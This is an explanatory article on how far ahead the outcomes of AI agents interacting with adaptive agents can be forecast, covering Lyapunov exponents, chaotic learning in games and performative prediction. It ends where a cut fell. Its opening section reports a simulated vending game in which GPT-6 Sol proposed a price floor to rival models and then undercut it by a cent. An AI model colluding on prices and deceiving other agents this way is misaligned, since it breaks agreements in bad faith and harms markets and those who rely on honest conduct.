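# How far ahead outcomes can be predicted when AI agents interact with other adaptive agents

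## What a forecast horizon is and how it is measured

A forecast horizon is the longest lead time at which a forecast of some quantity still meets a stated standard of accuracy. Lead time is the time between making a forecast and the moment it describes. The concept comes from meteorology, where weather services publish forecasts only a certain number of days ahead. It also applies to the consequences of an AI agent's actions. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, today usually by running a large language model (an AI model trained on text that produces text). These agents increasingly work among adaptive agents, meaning people, firms and other programs that change their behaviour in response to what others do. Those responses limit how far ahead anyone can foresee the results.

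Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulated business that shows the effect clearly. Each model starts with $500 and one vending machine and tries to earn as much as possible over a simulated year. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the company reports six solo runs for each of three models and four games in which the three ran machines at the same location. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 against its two rivals. Grok 4.7 made about $1,300 more than Claude Opus 5.5 when each ran alone, but finished $164 behind it when they shared a location. A forecast based on the solo runs would have overstated all three balances and put second and third place in the wrong order, though a $164 gap over four games is too small to be reliable evidence of that order.

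The players in an earlier game, from July 2026, were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. In the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quoted, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol promptly cut its own price to $2.14. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus then matched the $2.14, and Sol complained to the simulated management about the breach. A forecast of Opus's water sales based on its earlier sales would have failed at a lead time of one day. That doesn't show whether a forecast of its year-end balance would also have failed, because the balance has its own forecast horizon.

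### What a horizon belongs to

*The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) defines the ecological forecast horizon as the distance at which average forecast proficiency drops below a set threshold, beyond which the forecast is no longer good enough. Proficiency measures how useful a forecast is, and is usually some function of its accuracy and precision. The distance can be in time, in space or across an evolutionary tree.

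Somebody has to choose the measure and the threshold, so no system has a forecast horizon by itself. A horizon belongs to a quantity, an error tolerance, a baseline and a forecaster. (METR's "time horizon" is something else again: as Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explains, it is the time humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability.)

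The case studies in *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) show how much these choices matter. One tested forecasts of soil temperature at 13 French weather stations over 14 days in February 2022. The forecasts came from aiLand, a machine-learning model that imitates a physical land-surface model called ecLand. At the same stations and with the same tolerance of 1.5 degrees, aiLand's median horizon was six hours for the top five centimetres of soil, but the full 14 days of the test for the layer between five and twenty centimetres down.

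The baseline mattered as much. A baseline is a simple or established forecast that a better one must beat, such as "no change" or the long-run average. Wesselkamp and colleagues used ecLand as the baseline. They started aiLand from station measurements and ecLand without them, and found that aiLand's advantage lasted nearly two days in the layer between five and twenty centimetres. The same forecast of that layer therefore has a horizon of 14 days if it only has to be accurate enough, but less than two days if it has to beat ecLand.

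The forecast horizon also depends on how much error is tolerated. The group tested a model of forest growth against the yield classes that foresters use to grade productivity. With an error of one class allowed, the average horizon for Norway spruce was at most 35 years. With two classes allowed, the horizon for three of the five tree species reached the end of the simulation. The reference heights came partly from yield tables, which are themselves models, so the test is better evidence of how tolerance affects the horizon than of how well the forest model predicts growth.

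The horizon also depends on the forecaster's model. Petchey and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic predictability, which is what the best possible model could achieve, from its realised predictability, which is what the forecaster's current model achieves. Wesselkamp and colleagues use this distinction to define two measurable horizons. The potential horizon assumes that the model is perfect and that only the starting state is uncertain. The actual horizon is measured by comparing the model with observations. A long potential horizon and a short actual one suggest that the model is poor. Better models can lengthen the actual horizon, as they have in weather forecasting over the decades, with more computing power and better use of observations.

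### The formula for small errors

In many systems a small error grows in proportion to its own size, like a debt at compound interest. If the error at the start is δ₀, then after time t it is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt).

The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states of a system separate. *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (Almomani and Ajjarapu, 2026) defines it as the limit of (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀) as the time t goes to infinity and δ₀ goes to zero, where δ₀ is the initial difference between the states and δ(t) is the difference at time t. Small errors grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. A system with many variables has one exponent for each direction in which its state can vary, and the largest eventually determines how fast the total error grows or shrinks.

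Now let Δ be the largest error the user will tolerate. The horizon T is the time at which the growing error reaches it:

δ₀ e^(λT) = Δ.

Dividing by δ₀, taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Almomani and Ajjarapu credit the formula to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) traces the phrase "horizon of predictability" to James Lighthill in 1986.

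Suppose λ is 0.5 per step, the initial error δ₀ is 0.001 and the tolerance Δ is 0.1. The ratio Δ/δ₀ is 100, its natural logarithm is 4.6, and T is 9.2 steps. Reducing the initial error tenfold, to 0.0001, raises T by 4.6 steps to 13.8, and each further tenfold reduction adds another 4.6 steps.

| Initial error | Horizon when λ = 0.5 | Horizon when λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 steps | 9.2 steps |
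| 0.001 | 9.2 steps | 18.4 steps |
| 0.0001 | 13.8 steps | 27.6 steps |
| 0.00001 | 18.4 steps | 36.8 steps |

Halving the rate at which errors grow doubles every horizon. Doubling the 9.2-step horizon through better measurement alone requires an instrument a hundred times as accurate. Better data therefore extends the forecast horizon of an unstable system only slightly.

Angelidis and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb that meaningful predictions reach no further than two or three Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is 1/λ. In the example, that would be four to six steps. The rule is cruder than the formula because it amounts to assuming that the tolerance is only about 7 to 20 times the initial error. The same paper describes a case in which the forecaster knows the system's rule exactly and only the precision of the arithmetic limits the forecast. The system is the logistic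 map, x → 4x(1 − x), which has a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2, so any error doubles on average at each step. A computer that carries m decimal digits follows the true sequence for about 3.3m steps, or about 53 steps with 16 digits.

### Where the formula fails

The derivation allows for one error, made at the start, but real forecasts pick up new errors from random events or faults in the model. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) works out how such errors accumulate. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. Wang's bound covers one kind of error in world models with built-in symmetries, but the same arithmetic applies to any small error that enters at every step. If λ is positive, each new error grows exponentially. In the worked example, adding an error of 0.001 at every step cuts the horizon from nine whole steps to seven. If λ is zero, the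 errors simply add up, and the total reaches the tolerance of 0.1 after about 100 steps. If λ is negative, old errors fade while new ones arrive, and the total settles at a fixed level above zero.

Randomness in the system itself can shorten the forecast horizon even more. Petchey and colleagues simulated a chaotic population with and without chance variation in births and deaths, and forecast quality collapsed early when the variation was included.

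Forecasts can have a limited horizon even when the exponent is negative, although the formula implies an unlimited one. Wesselkamp and colleagues simulated two interacting species under seasonal forcing, with exponents between −0.42 and −0.34, and ran 50 copies that differed only in their starting populations. The forecasts lost their value after 25 generations for one species and 27 for the other, and after fewer than ten when they began shortly before a season of violent swings. The seasonal swings partly violate the assumptions of the statistical test, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The general point still holds because the exponent is a long-run average, and errors can grow for a while even in a system that shrinks them on average.

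Many quantities also have bounds. If a price always lies between $1.50 and $3.00, a forecast within that range can't be wrong by more than $1.50. At λ = 0.5, the formula predicts that an initial error of one cent will grow to about $1.50 in ten steps, but the growth must slow before then. The formula is therefore useful only for tolerances well below the quantity's full range.

Exponential growth is also an approximation that holds only while errors are so small that doubling an error doubles its effect. Competition between vending machines doesn't meet this condition. Sol's price was one cent below the agreed floor, and Opus lost all its water sales. The outcomes didn't separate gradually, so nobody could have measured a rate of separation beforehand.

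In some systems, forecast errors never grow exponentially. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a system with a regular cycle becomes practically impossible to forecast very far ahead, because small differences between model and system eventually make the prediction essentially random. A forecaster who misjudges the length of a cycle by 1% is half a cycle out after 50 cycles. Wang found the formula uninformative for a simulated pushing task in which λ was close to zero. The locally measured rate of error growth explained only 2% of the variation in how long the forecasts stayed accurate.

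When agents adapt, the most serious problem is that the system's rules can change. An estimate of λ applies only to a system whose rules stay the same during and after the measurement. Opus followed one pricing rule while it trusted the agreement and another after Sol broke it, so an estimate of λ made before the break would no longer describe the market.

### Ways to measure a horizon

The most direct method is to plot error against lead time. A forecaster makes forecasts from many starting dates, averages the errors at each lead time, and finds the lead time at which the average error crosses the tolerance. Petchey and colleagues did this in simulation, treating one run of their population model as the truth and a second run, with slightly wrong inputs, as the forecast. They measured the correlation between the two runs in a moving window and arbitrarily set the threshold at 0.5. The correlation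 began near 1 and fell close to zero within 30 generations. Individual forecasts failed at different times, so they recommend reporting a range of horizons along with the average.

In a seasonal system, forecast accuracy can fall below the threshold and later recover. Wesselkamp and colleagues measure the horizon up to the first failure, which is the cautious choice for anyone who has to rely on the forecast throughout.

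A perturbation test can be run without waiting for real-world outcomes, but only on a system that can be copied. The tester copies the system in its current state, makes one small change to the copy, runs both versions and records the distance between them at each step. If the logarithm of that distance at first rises in a straight line over time, the slope is an estimate of λ. The horizon is the time at which the distance exceeds the tolerance, for any forecaster whose error about the starting state is as large as the initial change. The 50 copies of the two-species model were a larger version of this test, which also works on a committee of language models.

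If nobody can copy the system, past records can sometimes replace the second run. Almomani and Ajjarapu describe several methods for doing this. The Rosenstein method searches a record for pairs of moments when the system was in nearly the same state, then measures how quickly the stretches that follow diverge. It works better on short, noisy records than most such methods, but any estimate from data is still sensitive to noise and to the length of the stretch examined. Adaptive agents make this harder because they remember past interactions. After two sellers have betrayed each other, their market may be in a different state even if its prices are the same as before.

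Replicate runs repeat the same system under the same conditions, with no deliberate change. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so two runs of an agent soon differ. The leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists a final balance of $15,515 ± $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra and $11,182 ± $2,094 for Claude Opus 5, averaged over five runs each. Relative to its average, Opus's result is almost three times as uncertain as GPT-6 Astra's. To measure a horizon, a tester has to follow the spread between runs day by day, not just at the end, and find the point at which it exceeds the tolerance.

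The remaining method defines the horizon as the point at which a forecast stops beating its baseline. A common score is one minus the ratio of the forecast's average error to the baseline's. It equals 1 for a perfect forecast and falls to zero when the forecast is no better than the baseline. This avoids an arbitrary tolerance, but a weak baseline makes any forecast look better than it is. For an agent's daily sales, "the same as yesterday" is fairly hard to beat in a quiet week but easy to beat on the day a rival cuts its price.

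### Path forecasts and aggregate forecasts

A path forecast predicts a specific sequence of events, such as which seller will cut its price and on what day. An aggregate forecast predicts an average, a total or a probability distribution, and it can remain accurate long after a path forecast has failed. In the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x), for example, a computer working to 16 digits can't predict the value after 100 steps. Yet for almost every starting value, the sequence spends exactly one third of its time below 0.25 in the long run, so a forecast of that fraction remains correct however far ahead it extends.

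Wang measured this kind of contrast in an artificial system with four separate parts. One never changed, one shrank towards a fixed value by a quarter at each step, one rotated steadily, and one was chaotic, with errors doubling at every step. Wang trained a model to predict a single step and then ran it for 90 steps on its own output. Wang counted a part as certifiable for as long as its error bound stayed within a chosen tolerance. The chaotic part was certifiable for only 3 to 10 steps across the tolerances tried, while the shrinking part was certifiable for all 90 steps at every tolerance. The constant and rotating parts also lasted all 90 steps, except at the strictest tolerance, where they failed after roughly 40 to 90 steps.

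Wang estimated the exponent of the model's own error growth at 0.690 to 0.692, close to the true value of 0.693. Loosening the tolerance lengthened the chaotic horizon only logarithmically, as the formula predicts.

Wang got this clear result from a system designed so that the chaotic part could not disturb the others. A quantity that shrinks towards a fixed value is also easy to predict in any case. Among adaptive agents, the details often affect the totals. If one early price cut decides which of three sellers survives, the final balances are at least as hard to predict as that price cut. An aggregate can be predicted further ahead than the details only when different paths lead to much the same aggregate, and this should be measured for each quantity.

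### The agent and its overseers

An overseer is a person or body, other than the agent, that must anticipate the agent's effects. It may be a developer, operator, evaluator or regulator. The agent and the overseer may want to forecast the same quantity, but they do so from different positions.

Participants and observers see different things. In the July game, the models could email one another under human names. Each knew that its rivals were models, as Сизов reported, but not which model used which name. Opus could see prices and messages, while Andon Labs, which ran the simulation, could follow all three sides of the correspondence. Opus would have had to predict Sol's price cut to $2.14, whereas Sol chose the cut and had to predict how Opus would respond.

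Being able to act makes a larger difference, because an agent in the middle of a task can observe again and adjust. Wang treats each new observation as resetting the error to its starting value. In the worked example, an agent that measures every nine steps therefore stays within its tolerance indefinitely, although it can never forecast more than nine steps ahead. An overseer who approves an agent in advance for a year of trading has to forecast the whole year. One who keeps watching gets the same new observations as the agent, but they help only if the overseer can also intervene. The simulated management in the vending game answered every complaint with a standard acknowledgement and never intervened. If it had begun to impose fines, the sellers would have started responding to it too, and it would have become another adaptive agent in the system it was trying to forecast.

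Only the overseer may be able to run the system again. Andon Labs can repeat a game, restore a saved state or alter a single email and see what changes, while the agent has to act during its one run. The overseer has this advantage only in simulations and tests, because nobody can replay a live market, and the overseer of one has the record of a single history.

The formula shows roughly how much each advantage helps while errors grow exponentially. When λ is 0.5, an agent that knows the present state ten times as precisely as its overseer can predict 4.6 steps further ahead, even if its horizon is already a hundred steps. Being allowed to observe the state again and change course helps much more than this added precision.

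## When learning agents never settle down

A Lyapunov exponent measured in a market no longer describes it once sellers change how they set prices. But if each seller revises its behaviour by a fixed formula, we can include the formula in the system's rules and the sellers' current behaviour in its state, and a Lyapunov exponent can then describe the whole system. Research on such systems has shown that players who follow simple, fixed rules can keep changing their behaviour forever in ways that nobody can predict far ahead, even without any chance events.

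In game theory, a payoff is what a player gains or loses from one combination of the players' moves. A strategy is the set of probabilities with which a player chooses its moves. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, and in its only equilibrium both players choose each move a third of the time. If learners always reached equilibrium, a forecaster could calculate that equilibrium and predict no further change.

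### A fixed rule for rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who gradually shift towards moves that have done well. Their model uses the replicator equation,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay].

Here xᵢ is the probability of the first player's move i, y is the second player's strategy and A is the table of payoffs. (Ay)ᵢ is the average payoff of move i against y, and x·Ay is the average payoff of the first player's whole strategy. A move that earns more than the whole strategy does on average becomes more frequent. The second player's strategy changes by an equation of the same form.

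A version with separate rounds is easier to follow by hand. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of each move by e^(βu), where u is that move's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In this example, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and β is 1. In one of Sato and colleagues' starting positions, the first player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 50%, 1% and 49%, and the second with 50%, 25% and 25%. The first player's average payoff is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for paper, 0 for rock and −0.25 for scissors. The first player therefore multiplies the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors by 1, 1.28 and 0.78, then rescales them.

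| Updates | First player: rock, paper, scissors | Second player: rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 1%, 49% | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| 1 | 56%, 1%, 43% | 67%, 21%, 13% |
| 2 | 64%, 3%, 33% | 76%, 18%, 6% |
| 4 | 67%, 19%, 14% | 75%, 24%, 1% |
| 6 | 32%, 63%, 6% | 45%, 54%, 0.5% |

The second player turns to rock because the first plays so much scissors. That makes paper profitable for the first player, and later for the second. By the sixth update both favour paper, so scissors will become more common next.

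Whether anyone can predict this pursuit depends on how ties are scored. Sato and colleagues gave the first player ε for a tie and the second −ε, which keeps the game zero-sum. With ε at zero, the strategies moved in regular loops and every Lyapunov exponent was zero. With ε at 0.5, the largest exponent depended on how often the first player chose paper at the start: it was 0.062 at 1%, 0.035 at 2%, 0.028 at 3%, 0.012 at 4% and about zero at 5%. With an exponent of 0.062, an error grows a hundredfold in about 74 units of time. In one unit, a move that scores 1 more than the average becomes e times as frequent.

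In this game, there are regular paths arbitrarily close to any chaotic path. A forecaster who knows the starting strategies only approximately may therefore be unable to tell whether errors will grow exponentially, and without knowing that, can't calculate a forecast horizon.

When the two players' tie payoffs add up to less than zero, play moves from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors, and each phase lasts longer than the one before by a regular amount. When they add up to more than zero, the lengths of the phases become irregular, so a forecaster can still predict which move will be favoured next but not when the switch will happen.

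Sato and colleagues also considered players who try to forecast their opponents. Even crude extrapolation is enough to exploit an opponent that learns in a regular way. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners end up either in equilibrium or in chaos, because neither leaves anything to exploit. People don't seem to reach either state. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reports persistent cycles across groups of laboratory players. The players met randomly chosen opponents, though, which probably made individual habits harder to exploit.

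### Complicated games

Rock-paper-scissors could be a special case. To find out what is typical, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random, with 50 moves for each player. Their players used a form of experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule that economists have fitted to the behaviour of people in experiments. Each player keeps a score Qᵢ, called an attraction, for every move and updates it by

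Qᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α) Qᵢ(t) + uᵢ(t),

where uᵢ(t) is again the average payoff of move i against the opponent's current strategy. The player then chooses move i with probability

xᵢ = e^(βQᵢ) / Σₖ e^(βQₖ).

The parameter α measures memory loss. At 0 the player weights all past payoffs equally, and at 1 only the latest payoff counts. The intensity of choice β sets how strongly the player favours moves with high scores. When α is 0, this learning rule is the round-by-round rule from the table above.

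A third parameter, Γ, is the correlation between the two players' payoffs. It is −1 in a zero-sum game and 0 when the payoffs are unrelated. Galla and Farmer found that strategies usually settled at a fixed point when Γ was near −1 and memory was short. With long memory and Γ near 0, strategies usually kept changing, either in a repeating cycle or chaotically. In the most complex runs, a move could be highly probable for a while and then fall to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷².

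The dimension of the chaos matters to a forecaster as much as its presence. Dimension is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the motion. If it is low, an observer can search past data for a moment that resembles the present and see what happened next. Finding a match within 10% on every quantity takes something like 100 observations in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. Galla and Farmer conclude that no learning method could benefit from past data when the dimension is very high, and they conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method. Their estimates are least certain when the dimension is high, because they discarded runs whose estimated dimension hadn't stabilised within a million steps, and only a small fraction of the highest-dimensional runs stabilised in that time.

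In the chaotic runs, the players' total payoff changed little for long periods and then fluctuated violently, much as prices do in financial markets. An observer who can't predict the next payoff may still be able to predict that a turbulent period will continue for a while.

It isn't clear how close real players come to these conditions. Galla and Farmer used published fits to laboratory data to estimate the ratio α/β at about 0.03, which can fall in the chaotic region if the game isn't zero-sum. But people in those experiments chose among only a few moves, and the ratio varied considerably from game to game.

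### More players, or fewer moves

An AI agent in a market usually faces more than one rival. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to any number of players p. Simulation quickly becomes impractical as players are added, since a game with ten players and ten moves each has a hundred billion payoffs. They therefore calculated where a single stable fixed point disappears in games with a very large number of moves.

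When the players' payoffs are uncorrelated, the calculation is short. Let r be β/α, and let q be the average squared probability of a move, rescaled so that the average probability is 1. A fixed point has to satisfy

ln q = r² q^(p−1).

Multiplying both sides by p − 1 and writing u for q^(p−1) gives

(ln u)/u = (p − 1) r².

The left side is never larger than 1/e, so a fixed point exists only if

α/β ≥ √((p − 1)e).

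With two players, α/β must be at least 1.65 for learning to settle. The minimum rises to 3.3 with five players and 16.5 with 101, so any given combination of memory loss and intensity becomes unstable once enough players join. In this model, two-player zero-sum games settle with any amount of memory loss, but with three or more players the memory loss must exceed a threshold.

Sanders and colleagues checked the calculation against simulations with up to five players. It matched well for two players with 50 moves each, but for five players with four moves each, it overstated how much of the parameter range was unstable.

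Failure to reach a single fixed point doesn't always mean chaos. What happens instead depends on whether the players' interests conflict:

| | α/β large (fast forgetting) | α/β small (long memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs negatively correlated | one stable fixed point | cycles or chaos |
| Payoffs positively correlated | one stable fixed point | several stable fixed points |

In the bottom right case, a forecaster can expect play to settle but may not know where, because the fixed point it reaches depends on the starting position.

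Chaos doesn't require many moves or many players either. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, found it with two players and two moves each. The game must contain a cycle of best replies, as in matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. The players must also react quickly. In the simplest case, with a payoff parameter A that measures how much each player gains by switching to the right move, the fixed point is stable only if

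βA ≤ √(2α − α²).

With α and β both at 0.8, play settles as long as A is below about 1.22. Above that threshold, Pangallo and colleagues found repeating cycles for some parameter values and chaos for others. Some of the chaos persisted when the players chose their moves at random in every round. This chaos has few dimensions and stays close to a regular cycle, so a careful opponent could partly predict it. Most randomly drawn 2 × 2 games had no such cycle and converged.

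### Why small differences grow under multiplicative weights

Simulations can't show that chaos occurs from every starting point, but *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) proves it for zero-sum games in which agents use multiplicative weights, a popular learning rule. This is the round-by-round rule from the rock-paper-scissors table, with a small step size in place of β = 1.

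*Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) explains that the proof of Lyapunov chaos follows a ball of starting points. Each point is a slightly different set of cumulative payoffs, the running totals from which the players calculate the probabilities of their actions. Cheung and Piliouras showed that the ball's volume grows exponentially. A set of diameter D in d dimensions has a volume of at most a constant times D^d, so if the volume grows like e^(ct), the diameter must grow at least as fast as e^(ct/d). Some points that began close together must then separate exponentially, which is what Lyapunov chaos means.

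This result depends on agents learning in separate rounds rather than continuously. In the continuous replicator equation, the volume stays constant in zero-sum games and play keeps returning close to where it began. With separate rounds, however small the steps, play drifts towards the edge of the range of possible strategies, where some moves are almost never played, and fluctuates there irregularly.

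A small change to the learning rule can reverse the outcome. In the optimistic version of multiplicative weights, a player replaces the latest payoff u(t) with 2u(t) − u(t−1), which amounts to assuming that the last change will repeat. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) showed that the ordinary rule expands volume in zero-sum games and contracts it in coordination games, where all players receive the same payoff, while the optimistic rule does the opposite. Optimistic players converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games but behave chaotically in coordination games. So an overseer who knows the game exactly, but not which of the two rules the agents use, can't tell whether small differences will grow.

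Cheung and Tao extended the proof to games that mix conflict with common interest, provided the conflict is strong enough. A randomly drawn two-player game has a chance above zero of being such a game.

### Will it ever happen?

Chaos limits prediction when a forecaster knows the starting position only imprecisely. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves that a different limit remains even when the forecaster knows the starting position exactly. This limit applies to predicting whether play from a given starting point will ever enter a given set of strategies, such as those that give a certain move a probability above 90%.

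Andrade and colleagues showed that learning in a suitably designed game is Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer program can, given unlimited time and memory. For any program and input, they can construct a starting strategy and a target set such that play enters the target set if and only if the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. So no method can determine, for every starting point and target set, whether learning in this game will reach the target set.

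The construction uses a result about fluids. Other mathematicians had found equations for motion on a 17-dimensional sphere that can simulate any computer. Andrade and colleagues placed the sphere in an 18-dimensional space, shifted it so that all coordinates were positive, and then translated the motion into the replicator equation for a game with a fixed payoff table.

Simulation can still answer any question with a deadline. An overseer who knows the rules and starting state of two pricing agents well enough can find out whether they will reach a certain price within a year by simulating that year. Only the question of whether they will ever reach it can't be answered by any general method. In a chaotic system, by contrast, the state next month may be harder to predict than the long-run average.

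The proof also has a narrow scope. It shows that a suitable game exists with at most about 10¹⁷ moves, though Andrade and colleagues expect that bound to be much too high. Many particular games remain easy to analyse. The proof applies to learning in continuous time. For multiplicative weights, they could imitate only computations with a known limit on their length, because the gap between it and the continuous-time rule may grow with every step. They regard convergence to equilibrium as a special case of the same question, but a special case can be easier, and their target sets represent finished computations, not equilibria.

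### What makes play settle

Shared incentives help learning agents settle down. In a potential game, a single quantity tracks every player's incentive to change, so players who each improve their own position also push that quantity in one direction. In a standard example, drivers choose between two roads. If they learn slowly, they approach an equilibrium in which both roads take the same time.

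If they learn quickly, they may never reach it. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, studied a large population choosing between two options that become more costly as more people use them. If everyone learns at the same rate a, the share x choosing the first option changes by

x′/(1 − x′) = [x/(1 − x)] e^(−a(x − b)),

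where x′ is the share in the next round and b is the equilibrium share. Near equilibrium, each round multiplies a small deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b), so play settles only if ab(1 − b) is below 2. With b at 60%, that means a learning rate below about 8.3. At a rate of 20, a population that starts at 50% goes to 88%, then 3%, then almost 100%, then 47%. Everyone leaves the crowded option at once and crowds the other. Bielawski and colleagues proved that fast enough learning leads to chaos whenever the two options have different cost functions, even when people start with different habits and learn at different rates.

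Yet the first four shares in this example average 60%, the equilibrium value. This is because each round changes the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x) by −a(x − b), so the average of x − b over T rounds is the total fall in that logarithm divided by aT. As long as the logarithm stays within bounds, this average shrinks towards zero as T grows. Bielawski and colleagues proved the same for mixed populations, although an individual's average behaviour may not converge.

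A forecast can get average use right and still misjudge welfare. The population's average total cost is higher when the shares swing than when they stay at equilibrium, because crowding raises an option's cost just when more people are using it.

Whether forgetting stabilizes play depends on how players use past payoffs. In Galla and Farmer's version of the rule, players add up their payoffs, and faster forgetting makes play more stable. Pangallo and colleagues also examined players who average their payoffs. For these players, the stability condition becomes βαA ≤ √(2α − α²), which is easier to satisfy when memory is longer. Players who forget quickly and respond weakly to their scores do settle down, but into nearly random choices that may be far from equilibrium.

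None of these results directly covers agents built on language models. Such an agent's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, and it adapts by reading a record of earlier events. A longer record gives it more memory, but longer memory stabilises one of the rules above and destabilises another, so the length of the record alone doesn't show whether play would settle. A perturbation test on the actual agents is a better guide than an analogy with either rule.

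### Forecasting play that never settles

In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies can remain predictable as long as both players keep their regret low. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned per round, on average, by playing the best single strategy in hindsight. Suppose the first player's average payoff is v and its regret is at most r₁. Then no strategy could have earned it more than v + r₁ against the second player's average strategy. If the second player's regret is at most r₂, the first player's average strategy earns at least v − r₂ against any reply. If both players used their average strategies, neither could gain more than r₁ + r₂ by switching, so these strategies approach equilibrium as regret falls to zero.

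This argument holds even if the strategies never converge. An overseer of two low-regret agents playing rock-paper-scissors could forecast that each move will make up about a third of a long match, yet be unable to predict which move will be common next week. The agents need a different forecast, because they benefit from knowing the opponent's next move rather than how often it plays each move in the long run.

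The result holds exactly only if average regret goes to zero. Multiplicative weights guarantees this only when players keep reducing their step size. With a constant step size, the averages are only guaranteed to come close to equilibrium. Outside zero-sum games and a few other classes, low regret leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium that may allow many different outcomes.

In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) propose another forecast for such games, a probability distribution over the places where play can end up. They draw a graph with a point for every combination of moves and an arrow wherever one player could do at least as well by switching. Some groups of points, called sink equilibria, have no arrows leading out, so play that enters one stays there. For players who learn with a little random noise, they can calculate how likely play is to end in each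 group when it starts from a definite combination of moves, and they use simulation to estimate the probabilities for other starting positions. The forecast is useful when the groups are small. In rock-paper-scissors, every combination eventually leads to every other, so the only group contains all of them and the forecast rules nothing out.

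## When a prediction changes the behaviour it predicts

Someone who silently watches a game of rock-paper-scissors doesn't affect it. But if the players hear a forecast of their next moves, or can guess it from what the forecaster does, they may change those moves and make the forecast wrong. This can happen even when the forecast is only one step ahead and the forecaster has perfect data about everything that has happened so far.

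### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

Suppose a town publishes a forecast every morning of how full its swimming pool will be that afternoon. Let p be the forecast, as a share of the pool's capacity, and a(p) the attendance that follows. People dislike crowds, so a higher forecast keeps more of them at home:

a(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

If the forecast were an empty pool, the pool would fill to 90% of capacity, and each ten-point increase in the forecast would lower attendance by six points. Attendance is therefore a(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, where p is the forecast and both are fractions of capacity. The forecast comes true only when p = a(p), so 1.6p = 0.9 and p = 0.5625.

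A forecaster who doesn't know this formula could publish the previous day's attendance as the new forecast. Each day, this multiplies the forecast's distance from 0.5625 by −0.6, so the forecasts converge to that value. If visitors respond more strongly, with a(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, a correct forecast still exists, at 0.5. But the same procedure multiplies the distance from 0.5 by −1.2 each day, so the forecasts swing further and further to either side of it.

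| Day | Forecast when a(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p | Forecast when a(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 54% | 38% |
| 3 | 58% | 64% |
| 4 | 55% | 33% |
| 5 | 57% | 71% |

In the second case, the town forecasts on day nine that the pool will be 93% full, and nobody comes. From then on the pool is full one day and empty the next. The forecaster's method causes this instability, which disappears if each new forecast moves only halfway from the old one towards the latest attendance. The error is then multiplied by −0.1 each day, and the second forecast is within one point of the correct value.

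Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call any prediction that influences the outcome it predicts performative.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this influence makes accurate public forecasts of the economy generally impossible. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the formal reply to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, proved that a public forecast can change the outcome and still be correct. For the pool, the proof starts with the fact that attendance can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. If attendance a(p) also changes without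 jumps as the forecast p rises from 0% to 100%, it must equal p for at least one forecast.

The proof fails if the response jumps. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. No single forecast is correct, and publishing each outcome as the next forecast makes the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that jumps are common in practice, because people often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold.

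### When retraining settles

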